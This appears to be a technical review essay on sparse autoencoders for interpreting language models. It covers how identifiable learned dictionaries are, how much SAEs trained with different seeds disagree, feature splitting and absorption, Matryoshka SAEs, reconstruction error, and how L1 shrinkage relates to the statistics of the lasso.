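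Some results applied specifically to autoencoders. In 2017 Akshay Rangamani and co-authors analysed an autoencoder with one ReLU layer, essentially an SAE without the penalty, on data from a sparse, incoherent dictionary. They proved that the expected gradient of the squared error nearly vanishes close to the true dictionary, and that a ReLU layer can pick out which features are active. This too is a local result. The Conjecture report cited two further encouraging sources. One was a textbook proof by John Wright and Yi Ma that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations of known directions. The other was a 2022 paper by James Whittington and co-authors, in which autoencoders with sparse, non-negative activations recovered the true factors under certain constraints.

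So researchers had good theoretical reasons to try SAEs, but no theorem showing that an SAE trained from scratch on imperfectly sparse data would find the right dictionary.

### Which assumptions language models were known to break

By October 2023, researchers knew or could easily have seen that several conditions of these theorems were doubtful for language models.

- Features should occur in varied combinations, ideally independently. Those of natural text do not. A passage about labradors is also about dogs, so the data contain no examples of the narrower feature without the broader one, and this matters for feature splitting.
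- The dictionary should have the right number of directions. Elhage and colleagues had already listed the unknown number of features as a difficulty in 2022.
- The data should contain little or no noise. For a known, incoherent dictionary, later theorems limit the damage: the error in the code is at most a constant multiple of the noise. The uniqueness theorems for unknown dictionaries assumed none, and the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues left part of the activation unexplained.
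- Each feature should have one fixed direction, and few should be active at a time. Nobody knew whether either was true, and checking would have required the true dictionary.

The first condition clearly did not hold, and nobody could meet the second except by luck. Neither failure by itself rules out recovery, because a theorem's conditions are sufficient for recovery and a method often works when they do not hold. Only an experiment could show how much the violations mattered, and researchers ran a relevant one in 2022.

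### The Conjecture experiments

Conjecture's toy data had 512 true features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Sharkey and his co-authors made some features more common than others and added correlations between them. SAEs recovered the features almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times too large. The classical coherence theorem did not guarantee this result, because random directions in 256 dimensions overlap too much for it to guarantee recovery with more than two active features.

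Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with, so the team needed indirect tests. One relied on identifiability. They reasoned that a learned dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right", so two SAEs with different starting points should agree if both dictionaries are large enough to contain all the true features. This test worked on toy data, but on their small language model the SAEs learned the mismatched dictionaries mentioned earlier, and no size stood out as correct. The team also looked for latents that never activate, as a sign that the dictionary had become too large, but found none even in the largest dictionaries.

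The report lists seven possible reasons. Three of them came up earlier: dictionaries that were too small, noise in the data, and training that was too short for the latents to converge, even though the loss had nearly stopped falling. The other four are:

- Real features might not have consistent directions. Each might be better described by a distribution over directions.
- The activations in the layer they studied are mostly positive, unlike the toy data.
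- The toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions, and real models might have many more.
- The toy data might have had the wrong correlations, or too little variation in how often features occur.

Later studies confirmed that at least three of the items on this list matter, as described below. But the paper presented them only as possibilities and did not endorse any in particular. The list also mixes problems that more computing power would fix with one that would undermine the whole project, since there is no true dictionary to find if features have no consistent directions.

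In early 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge pursued the more hopeful explanations in *Minor sparse coding update*. They raised the number of toy features to eight times the number of dimensions, changed how the features' frequencies fell off, and switched to a much smaller language model. The toy and real results now looked more alike, but because both setups had changed, it is hard to tell which change helped. They labelled six of 31 sampled latents from the language model as polysemantic or possibly so. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the original SAEs had been undertrained.

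A June 2023 follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, examined the disagreement more closely. Across various dictionary sizes, some latents had close matches in a dictionary of another size, while the rest matched about as well as random vectors would. Before the scale-up began, then, researchers had documented in small models that only part of a learned dictionary was reproducible. They did not yet know whether this would hold with more data and larger models.

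### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. Their first pair, each with 32,768 latents, was trained on Pythia-160M activations for the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

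Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs helped only slowly. Across nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Many of these unshared latents had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise, and any single SAE had probably missed much that another would find.

Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement among smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2. So some of the people who expected stable dictionaries in 2024 had evidence for that view, and the move to TopK and larger dictionaries during the scale-up probably made dictionaries less stable.

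Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the non-convexity of the loss, which means training can arrive at different solutions. Hillar and Sommer had identified non-convexity as an obstacle in 2011, so earlier work implied that runs could learn different dictionaries, but not that most of the dictionary would differ. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected more overlap.

Sharkey's suspicion about undertraining was partly right. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, even though reconstruction at these smaller budgets was already close to that of the full-data SAE. Conjecture had used roughly 15 million activations,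 so its SAEs could easily have had a nearly flat loss and an unfinished dictionary, as Sharkey and his colleagues had suggested. But undertraining can't explain all the disagreement between SAEs, because the ones that disagreed on Pythia-160M had been trained on 8 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training approaches the best solution and that this solution is unique up to the order of its features, neither of which the older theory could guarantee for language models.

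### Good reconstruction without recovery

Agreement between SAEs tests whether their results are reproducible, but testing whether they are correct requires data with known features, as in Conjecture's toy experiment. Korznikov and colleagues ran a much harder version of that experiment, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension instead of 2. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and target L0, which no one could do for a real model.

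In the easier version, where all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. With these numbers the coherence theorem covers at most five active features, so the theorem did not guarantee this result. Three other modern designs failed on the same data. One, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counted as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

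The harder version made some features far more common than others, as they are in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. The low figure, which has attracted the most attention, does not hold for every SAE.

This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which guarantee recovery only when reconstruction is perfect. An SAE that explains 71% of the variance is far from perfect. A careful reader of Hillar and Sommer would have known in 2011 that partial reconstruction comes with no guarantee, but only an experiment could show how badly recovery can fail at a given level of reconstruction.

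Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual tests on real models would reveal such a failure. They trained three partly random versions of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, the second did the same with the encoder directions, and the third let the decoder directions change only if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

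The third baseline can still learn a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's good scores are therefore weak evidence that trained SAEs have learned nothing. They are better evidence against the tests, which give a dictionary with restricted directions nearly the same scores as an unrestricted one. Researchers relied on tests of this kind during the scale-up to judge whether SAEs were working.

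### Repairing SAEs with the old theory

If SAEs fail because they don't meet the conditions in the older theory, restoring those conditions should help. Nelson and colleagues tried to correct the mismatches they had identified. They let latents take negative values, added a penalty to limit overlap between directions that are active together, and replaced the single encoder pass with five steps modelled on a classical sparse coding algorithm.

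They also showed that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents activate. For some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents. So they measured agreement between runs by both the average similarity of matched directions and the overlap between the sets of active latents.

On synthetic data generated from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the repairs made two runs agree almost perfectly. The average similarity between their dictionaries rose from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.999, and the overlap between their active sets rose from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, with the same dimensions and dictionary size, the SAE with all the repairs did slightly worse than the TopK SAE, with a similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.81 and an overlap of 0.38 compared with 0.40. Allowing negative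 values without the other two changes gave the best agreement there, with a similarity of 0.87 and an overlap of 0.63.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle, because the fully repaired SAE reconstructed the activations best and still did not settle on one dictionary. The synthetic data were exactly sparse, had no noise and came from a true dictionary. Real activations may satisfy none of these conditions, which could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It counts against the claim that SAE researchers could have avoided the problem by reading the sparse coding literature more closely, since a team that did so and applied what it read got mixed results on a real model.

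Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Assuming that a true dictionary exists, they prove that even an SAE much too small to hold it will recover the most common features if its sparsity is set appropriately, its loss is close to the best possible and no feature depends too much on another. Larger SAEs should then keep those features and add rarer ones. In the paper's tests on two text embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

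This is compatible with the seed experiments. Peng and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, and they started from a small dictionary, where agreement tends to be higher. The 3,000 or so persistent directions would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents shared by all their SAEs were the ones that fired most often, and in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the features that SAEs recovered were the common ones.

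The idea that SAEs find common features first predates all of these papers. Conjecture mentioned in its 2022 report that a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common features. In June 2023, a reader who had studied the report's toy results hypothesized that such a dictionary learns the true features in descending order of frequency.

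## Feature splitting and absorption

A larger SAE dictionary does, to some extent, keep the common features and add rarer ones, as one would expect if SAEs find the most common features first. But an SAE can also lower its loss by using latents for common combinations of features, and a calculation with two or three latents shows why.

### Why combining features lowers the penalty

If two features have directions f₁ and f₂ that are at right angles and have length 1, and both are active at strength 1, then x = f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature can reconstruct x exactly with activations of 1 and 1, which have an L1 norm of 2. An SAE with a single latent for the combination can also reconstruct x exactly. Since f₁ + f₂ has length √2, a latent of length 1 in that direction needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which makes the L1 penalty 29% lower.

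Other strengths give the same result. Perpendicular features of strengths a and b incur a sparsity penalty of a + b as separate latents and √(a² + b²) as one. The combined latent always has the lower penalty unless the features share a direction, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together.

A single-pass encoder can do this. One latent takes the inner product of x with f₁ − f₂ and another with f₂ − f₁, so both are zero when the features are equally strong. A third uses f₁ + f₂, with an offset that keeps it at zero unless both features are present. Anyone who uses the first latent to detect feature 1 will miss inputs where feature 2 is just as strong.

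A latent for the combination takes up a place in the dictionary. Suppose there is room for only three latents, and a third feature of strength 1 sometimes occurs alone. The SAE can use its last latent for this feature or for the combination. With λ = 0.1, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, and ignoring the third feature raises it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. So the combined latent gives a lower total loss if the pair is more than 16 times as common as the third feature. With λ = 0.5, the pair has to be only 2.4 times as common, and features of real text differ in frequency by much more than that.

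Absorption doesn't require an extra latent. Suppose the two features are "dog" and "labrador", again at right angles and with strength 1. Every labrador is a dog, so the SAE never has to represent "labrador" without "dog". Its labrador latent can represent both features, and the dog latent can stay off for labradors.

| Input | One latent per feature | L1 | L0 | With absorption | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
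| Dog, not a labrador | dog 1 | 1 | 1 | dog 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | dog 1, labrador 1 | 2 | 2 | labrador 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The dictionary is the same size, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the dog latent now fires on every dog except labradors.

Training can also reach this solution in small steps. If the SAE moves a fraction δ of the dog direction into the labrador latent, the two latents' activations on a labrador add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. *A is for Absorption* gives a similar proof, but it lets the labrador latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs the dog direction, so the total falls from 2 to 1. Absorption lowers the loss either way, but the proof overstates the gain for an SAE whose directions have a fixed length.

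Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in an SAE with four latents, which they trained on artificial activations made from four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, though it had no spare latents for combinations. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned exactly the pattern in the table. Absorption was partial when the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

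### Counting latents instead of adding up activations

An L0 penalty makes the incentive stronger. A combined latent lowers L0 by one whatever the angle between the features, while the reduction in L1 depends on that angle. For two features with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the combined activation is 1.73, so L1 falls by only 0.27.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit the number of active latents per input. Absorption frees one of those latents to represent something else, which helps only if the limit is tight. Chanin and colleagues tested BatchTopK, which applies the limit to the average over a batch, on 12 artificial features, one of which occurred only with another. At the frequencies they chose, an input had 2.14 active features on average, slightly more than the average of two latents they allowed. Full absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.90, which is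 within the limit, and the SAE did learn to absorb.

L0 also removes the sparsity benefit of partial absorption. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature under an L1 penalty, its latent sometimes fired at about 0.2 on inputs where the specific feature was present, as a small correction. Such a correction adds little to an L1 penalty but counts as much as a full activation under L0, so an SAE then gains only by switching the general latent off completely. The change from L1 to TopK during the scale-up therefore removed the L1 penalty's shrinkage but not the reason for absorption.

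### What earlier fields had noticed

Splitting resembles what happens in vector quantisation, a compression method that replaces each data point with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A longer list divides the data into smaller groups. A standard procedure for building the list, which Yoseph Linde, Andrés Buzo and Robert Gray published in 1980, repeatedly splits each entry into two. Engineers chose the list's length to suit the compression they needed, not to match a true number of groups. Anyone who thought of SAEs as a kind of clustering would therefore have expected splitting. They would have had less reason to expect absorption, because vector quantisation assigns each data point only one entry, never both a general and a specific one.

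Research on hierarchical sparse coding came closer to anticipating absorption. The tree-structured method that Jenatton and colleagues published in 2011 penalises each entry together with everything below it. In a simple version, each entry adds to the penalty the length of the vector formed by its own activation and those of its descendants. With "labrador" below "dog", the penalty is √2 + 1 (2.41) for the code that keeps the two separate and √2 + √2 (2.83) for the absorbed code. The tree penalty therefore favours the separate code, which reverses the incentive in the table above.

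*A is for Absorption* lists this method among the promising remedies, so a possible fix had existed for twelve years when the scale-up began. However, the method requires choosing the shape of the tree beforehand, and nobody knows the right shape for a language model. Proposing a way to build hierarchies is also not the same as warning that ordinary sparse coding makes features for general concepts fail to activate in some cases where they apply, so absorption remains "implied" on the grades used here.

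The nearest precedent for a very large dictionary comes from work on photographs. Sparse coding of natural images usually produces Gabor functions, which look like small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, increased the number of dictionary elements to nearly ten times the number of dimensions and found new types of element. The larger dictionaries could approximate images equally well with a lower L1 norm, but they were only modestly better at removing noise.

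The lower L1 norm could mean that some of the new elements were combinations, or that they captured parts of images that the smaller dictionary had missed. The new types matter more here because they were not just narrower Gabor functions, so a small dictionary was not simply a coarse version of a large one. A reader in 2023 could have taken this as a warning that an SAE's contents would depend on its size. They could not have learned about absorption from it, because people can notice that a latent misses some examples of a concept only if the concept has a name. People know that a dog latent should fire on labradors, but they have no comparable list of patches on which a striped pattern should be active.

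### Anthropic's base64 latents

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting most clearly in base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

At first the three latents looked like a fault, since each fired on only some base64 strings. One turned out to prefer letters and another digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent made another digit less likely. This is because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The third latent had no obvious rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

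So the split had revealed distinctions that mattered for the language model's predictions, including one that nobody had thought to look for. This encouraged the view that feature splitting was benign. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a smaller dictionary would usefully summarize these features with broader latents. On this view, choosing the correct number of latents mattered less than people had feared.

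A 2008 result already counted against part of this conjecture. As Dorrell explains, Francis Bach and his co-authors had studied dictionary learning with a wide enough dictionary. If an input activates two latents, a single new latent pointing at the input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 norm. With no limit on dictionary size, one optimal solution therefore has a latent for every data point. Points in the same direction can share a latent, but a new mixture of features lies in a new direction, so the unlimited dictionary would be closer to a list of the data than a list of features. Real SAEs are far from this limit because they have far fewer latents than training activations, but the result makes the unlimited dictionary a poor definition of the true features.

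The October 2023 paper expresses less confidence than its conjecture suggests. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Bricken and colleagues had expected the model to represent "the" and "physics" separately, and wondered why the SAE had a single latent for the pair. They pointed out that one latent per pair is sparser than two and wrote that "our L1 penalty may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity". They still thought that many of the pairs were probably real, because a feature for the pair would let a language model make sharper predictions than it could by adding up the separate effects of "the" and "physics".

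They had also recorded a case of absorption a year before the term existed. Their main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five random examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. They described this as features collaborating. That description is fair if the question is whether the dictionary as a whole covers Arabic, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the main latent as a detector.

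### Demian Till's objection

In early 2024 Demian Till argued that the split latents were composites produced by the training objective. His example resembles the three-latent calculation above. Two common features often occur together, a third is rare, and the SAE uses its last latent for the common pair. Widening the dictionary may not solve the problem, because the two common features can occur in many proportions. Each proportion has its own best direction, and these directions could use up the new latents too.

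Till's account also explains the clusters. If one latent stands for "the" in topology and another for "the" in complex analysis, both contain the direction for "the", so they point in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues had explained this similarity by supposing that the language model packs related features close together. Their evidence could not distinguish between the two explanations, which disagree about whether a split latent can be broken down into simpler features.

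As a remedy, Till suggested an extra penalty on latents that point in similar directions. But if the model's own related features lie close together, as Bricken and colleagues believed, the penalty would distort them.

In judging what people knew, the timing of Till's argument matters more than the remedy. It came after the October 2023 cut-off but before the one in May 2024. Till predicted that SAEs would learn combinations of features, reasoning only from the loss function and the fact that some features occur together more often than others.

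### Taking the latents apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both accounts directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They illustrate the worry with Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, two of which activate for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time.

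They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared neighbouring sizes by adding latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, the latent had added new information. If it got worse, the latent had duplicated information the smaller SAE already contained. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

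By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smallest SAE. So a small dictionary leaves out some of what a larger one contains, as well as summarising it, as one might have expected from Olshausen's image dictionaries. Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one, which composition explains better than ordinary splitting.

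To examine such latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each of 49,152 directions from about four of them. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, as one would expect if the latents in large dictionaries are combinations of those in smaller ones.

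The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Since the four wrong options were random latents, a rough match of topic would often have been enough.

These results support Till, but they don't refute Bricken and colleagues. Nearly half the variance remained unexplained, so the Einstein latent may well contain something specific to Einstein. Also, a person can describe Einstein as a famous German scientist even if the language model has a feature for Einstein himself. The experiment does undermine the hope that the right dictionary size would settle the matter, because small SAEs missed information and large ones contained latents that could be broken down. Leask and colleagues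 recommend trying several sizes for each task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

### Measuring absorption

Measuring absorption requires knowing when a general latent should have fired, so Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, where the right answer is always known. They trained linear probes to predict a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for SAE latents that also identified that letter.

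In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent for words that start with S had a fairly good F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's hits that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

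The language model used this information. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less confident that the word starts with S. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, switching it off had almost no effect.

They then searched for such cases automatically. A word counted as absorbed if the probe got its first letter right, none of the latents for that letter activated, and one other latent, at least slightly similar to the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. By this definition, they found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included hundreds that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma-2-2B, and smaller sets of L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and varied widely from letter to letter.

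This strict definition probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model then moves the spelling information to another position in the text. However, spelling is especially prone to absorption because "short" always starts with S, whereas most pairs of concepts are less strictly linked. In the artificial data, imperfect links produced only partial absorption, so the rates for first letters may not carry over to concepts such as deception, which safety researchers care about more.

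Some splits are harmless. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l, and anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both. Absorption is worse because the main latent fails to fire in seemingly arbitrary cases, and looking at the examples that activate it most strongly doesn't reveal them.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy trains a dictionary so that parts of it have to work on their own. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) describes a version that sums ten losses at each training step. One loss uses the whole dictionary, and each of the other nine uses only the latents up to a randomly chosen point. The latents that contribute most to reconstruction come first.

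The labrador example shows why this works. Suppose the dictionary stops after "dog" and before "labrador". If the dog latent does not fire on a labrador, nothing else can represent it, and the squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is about 1. With the L1 penalty from earlier and λ = 0.1, the gain from firing is about 16 times the gain from absorption when both latents are available. The dog latent therefore keeps firing on labradors even if the loss only occasionally separates the two latents. But a random stopping point rarely falls between latents that are next to each other in the order, and Nabeshima suspected that absorption could still occur in that case.

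On artificial data with a tree of features, ordinary SAEs developed holes but Matryoshka SAEs did not. Nabeshima then trained large SAEs, with about 25,000 latents, on a four-layer language model for children's stories. One latent in a small SAE with 300 latents fired on female names and words such as "she" and "girl". The large Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activations correlated with that latent's at 0.98, while the closest match in the large ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she". Matryoshka SAEs also preserved the small SAEs' latents better in most other parts of the model. Nabeshima could still find examples that looked like absorption but thought they were rarer, based on inspection rather than a count.

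The improvement came with worse reconstruction. At the same L0, a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed activations only about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because an SAE that represents a labrador with two latents needs a higher L0 than one in which one latent absorbs the other. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0 therefore favours SAEs with more absorption. Researchers often compared SAEs this way, so some apparent progress could have come from increased absorption.

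The ideas behind this remedy also predate the scale-up. Nabeshima credits a 2014 method called nested dropout and a 2022 paper on Matryoshka representations. Like Jenatton's trees, these useful tools were available before researchers knew they had the problem.

### A derivation that took until 2026

The most general explanation so far starts from conditions like those Gribonval and Schnass derived in 2010. Dorrell examines what must be true of a dictionary that no small change can improve. A latent is stable if the other latents still vary over their full range while it is off. But when "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unless their directions are identical.

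The earlier calculation gives the same result when the two directions have cosine similarity c. If the SAE moves a small fraction δ of the dog direction into the labrador latent, the dog latent's activation on labradors falls by δ and the labrador latent's rises by about cδ. Since c is less than 1, the total activation falls. Splitting and absorption both remove this instability by replacing a concept and its special case with categories that do not overlap.

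Dorrell tested the rule on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small with ordinary web text. On that kind of text, none of the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 frequently active latents broke the rule. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired on so much French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Finding such pairs only on unfamiliar text is what one would expect if training removes them, which supports Dorrell's view that splitting comes from the tool.

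The derivation assumes that each input gets its best possible code, which a simple encoder may not find, and it does not predict how often absorption will occur in a given SAE. Still, the central step is about as short as the one for shrinkage. It needs one further premise, that some features imply others (anything that is a labrador is also a dog), which was already uncontroversial in 2022. Absorption was therefore implied well before October 2023.

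The formal version probably took until 2026 because earlier theorists usually asked when an algorithm would recover a true dictionary. They had little reason to describe what happens when the assumptions behind recovery fail, as they do for dogs and labradors. The mathematics was not the obstacle, since Dorrell describes the paper's contribution as interpreting conditions close to the 2010 ones and using them to explain SAEs.

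The connection was not obvious even to specialists. In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) cite the 2010 paper but write that such results "do not directly address" SAEs and related methods. They present their work as the first theoretical explanation of absorption, but they define absorption as one latent responding to several features. In their main example, one latent fires for two unrelated features while another never fires. This is quite different from the original problem, in which a general latent misses its special cases. About six months later, Dorrell explained the original problem using conditions like those in the 2010 paper.

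Till's informal argument appeared within months of the base64 result and used only the loss that every SAE researcher was already minimising. The older literature could have supplied the proof, but a published example of splitting that needed explaining seems to have prompted the argument.

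## Reconstruction error

An SAE can absorb features and still reconstruct its input perfectly, as in the labrador example. In practice, though, SAEs always leave out part of the activation. This error comes partly from the L1 penalty, partly from the encoder and partly from features missing from the dictionary. Some may also come from activity that is not a sparse sum of directions. Earlier work anticipated some of these sources much better than others, and the source it described best is probably not the largest.

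### How much SAEs left out

Researchers report the error in two ways. They give the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, and they measure how much worse the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x inside it.

Bricken and colleagues relied mainly on the second measure. With their main dictionary of 4,096 latents, replacing the layer's real activations with reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero, so they said that the dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. Their dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. These figures make the SAE look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero is a drastic baseline. Bricken and colleagues considered such percentages overestimates, and in informal tests they got similarly high ones by training a transformer with a small layer in place of the original.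 They said the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer their features explain.

In a large model, even a small loss of accuracy corresponds to a large reduction in training compute. Gao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 running on reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues reported the share of variance explained instead. Their three SAEs each explained at least 65%, leaving up to 35% unexplained, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. About 65% of the largest SAE's 34 million latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so its effective size was smaller than that total.

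Both Anthropic teams expected that much of the reconstruction error came from features the SAE had not learned yet. Bricken and colleagues described a long tail of features, in which each further gain in loss recovered needs more latents than the last. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in the model. If they were right, larger SAEs would gradually remove this part of the error. The other sources of error matter because a larger dictionary would not remove them.

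### Shrinkage

As shown earlier, an SAE with an L1 penalty outputs a − λ/2 for a feature of strength a. In the one-latent example, where the target is 2 and the loss is (2 − z)² + z, the best output is 1.5.

Statisticians had known this for decades in a different setting. In 1996, Robert Tibshirani's "Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso" introduced the lasso, a form of regression that limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Finding a sparse code for one activation is the same problem: the dictionary directions are the predictors, the entries of x are the observations, and the latent activations are the coefficients. Tibshirani showed that when the predictors are at right angles, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. This operation, called soft thresholding, follows the same rule.

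Shrinkage was one of Tibshirani's aims, though. A regression on a small, noisy sample tends to exaggerate its coefficients, and pulling them towards zero often improves predictions on new data. Someone who knew the lasso only as a way to make predictions could have thought the L1 penalty was harmless, as the reader who replied to Sharkey apparently did.

Later papers treated shrinkage as a defect. In 2001 Jianqing Fan and Runze Li argued that a good penalty should set small coefficients to zero, make the estimates change smoothly with the data, and leave large coefficients nearly unbiased. The L1 penalty fails the last of these. Fan and Li proposed a penalty that stops increasing once a coefficient is large. In 2006 Hui Zou proposed weighting the L1 penalty separately for each coefficient, with lower weights for those that a first estimate had found to be large. Zou also showed that the ordinary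 lasso can keep selecting the wrong predictors no matter how much data it has. Another common remedy was to use the lasso to select the predictors and then refit their coefficients without a penalty.

By 2006 the literature contained both the diagnosis and several remedies. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues suggested trying penalties other than "a simple L1 penalty on activations", but they proposed this as a general way to improve the algorithm and didn't mention shrinkage. Sharkey drew the connection a few months later, in his review of Conjecture's report. He added that the effect had already appeared in experiments he knew of from private correspondence, so he may have learned of it from data as much as from theory.

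The 2024 redesigns resemble the older remedies. Gated SAEs select the active latents and estimate their strengths separately, and apply the L1 penalty only to the selection. This is close to selecting predictors with the lasso and then refitting them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct activations equally well.

In July 2024 the same group introduced JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. The penalty counts active latents, so the loss in the one-latent example becomes (2 − z)² + 1 for any z above zero, which is smallest at the correct value, z = 2. Fan and Li had discussed the same trade-off in regression, where such a rule removes the bias but makes the estimate jump as the data change. The jump also makes training harder, because the count gives no useful gradient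 and the group had to approximate one. The TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4 have no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes down the strength of an active latent.

The statistics papers would not have resolved every problem with the penalty. Templeton and colleagues tried a tanh penalty, which levels off for large activations much like Fan and Li's. It improved the usual measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. They went back to L1 for their 34-million-latent SAE, although they believed that shrinkage "significantly harms" performance.

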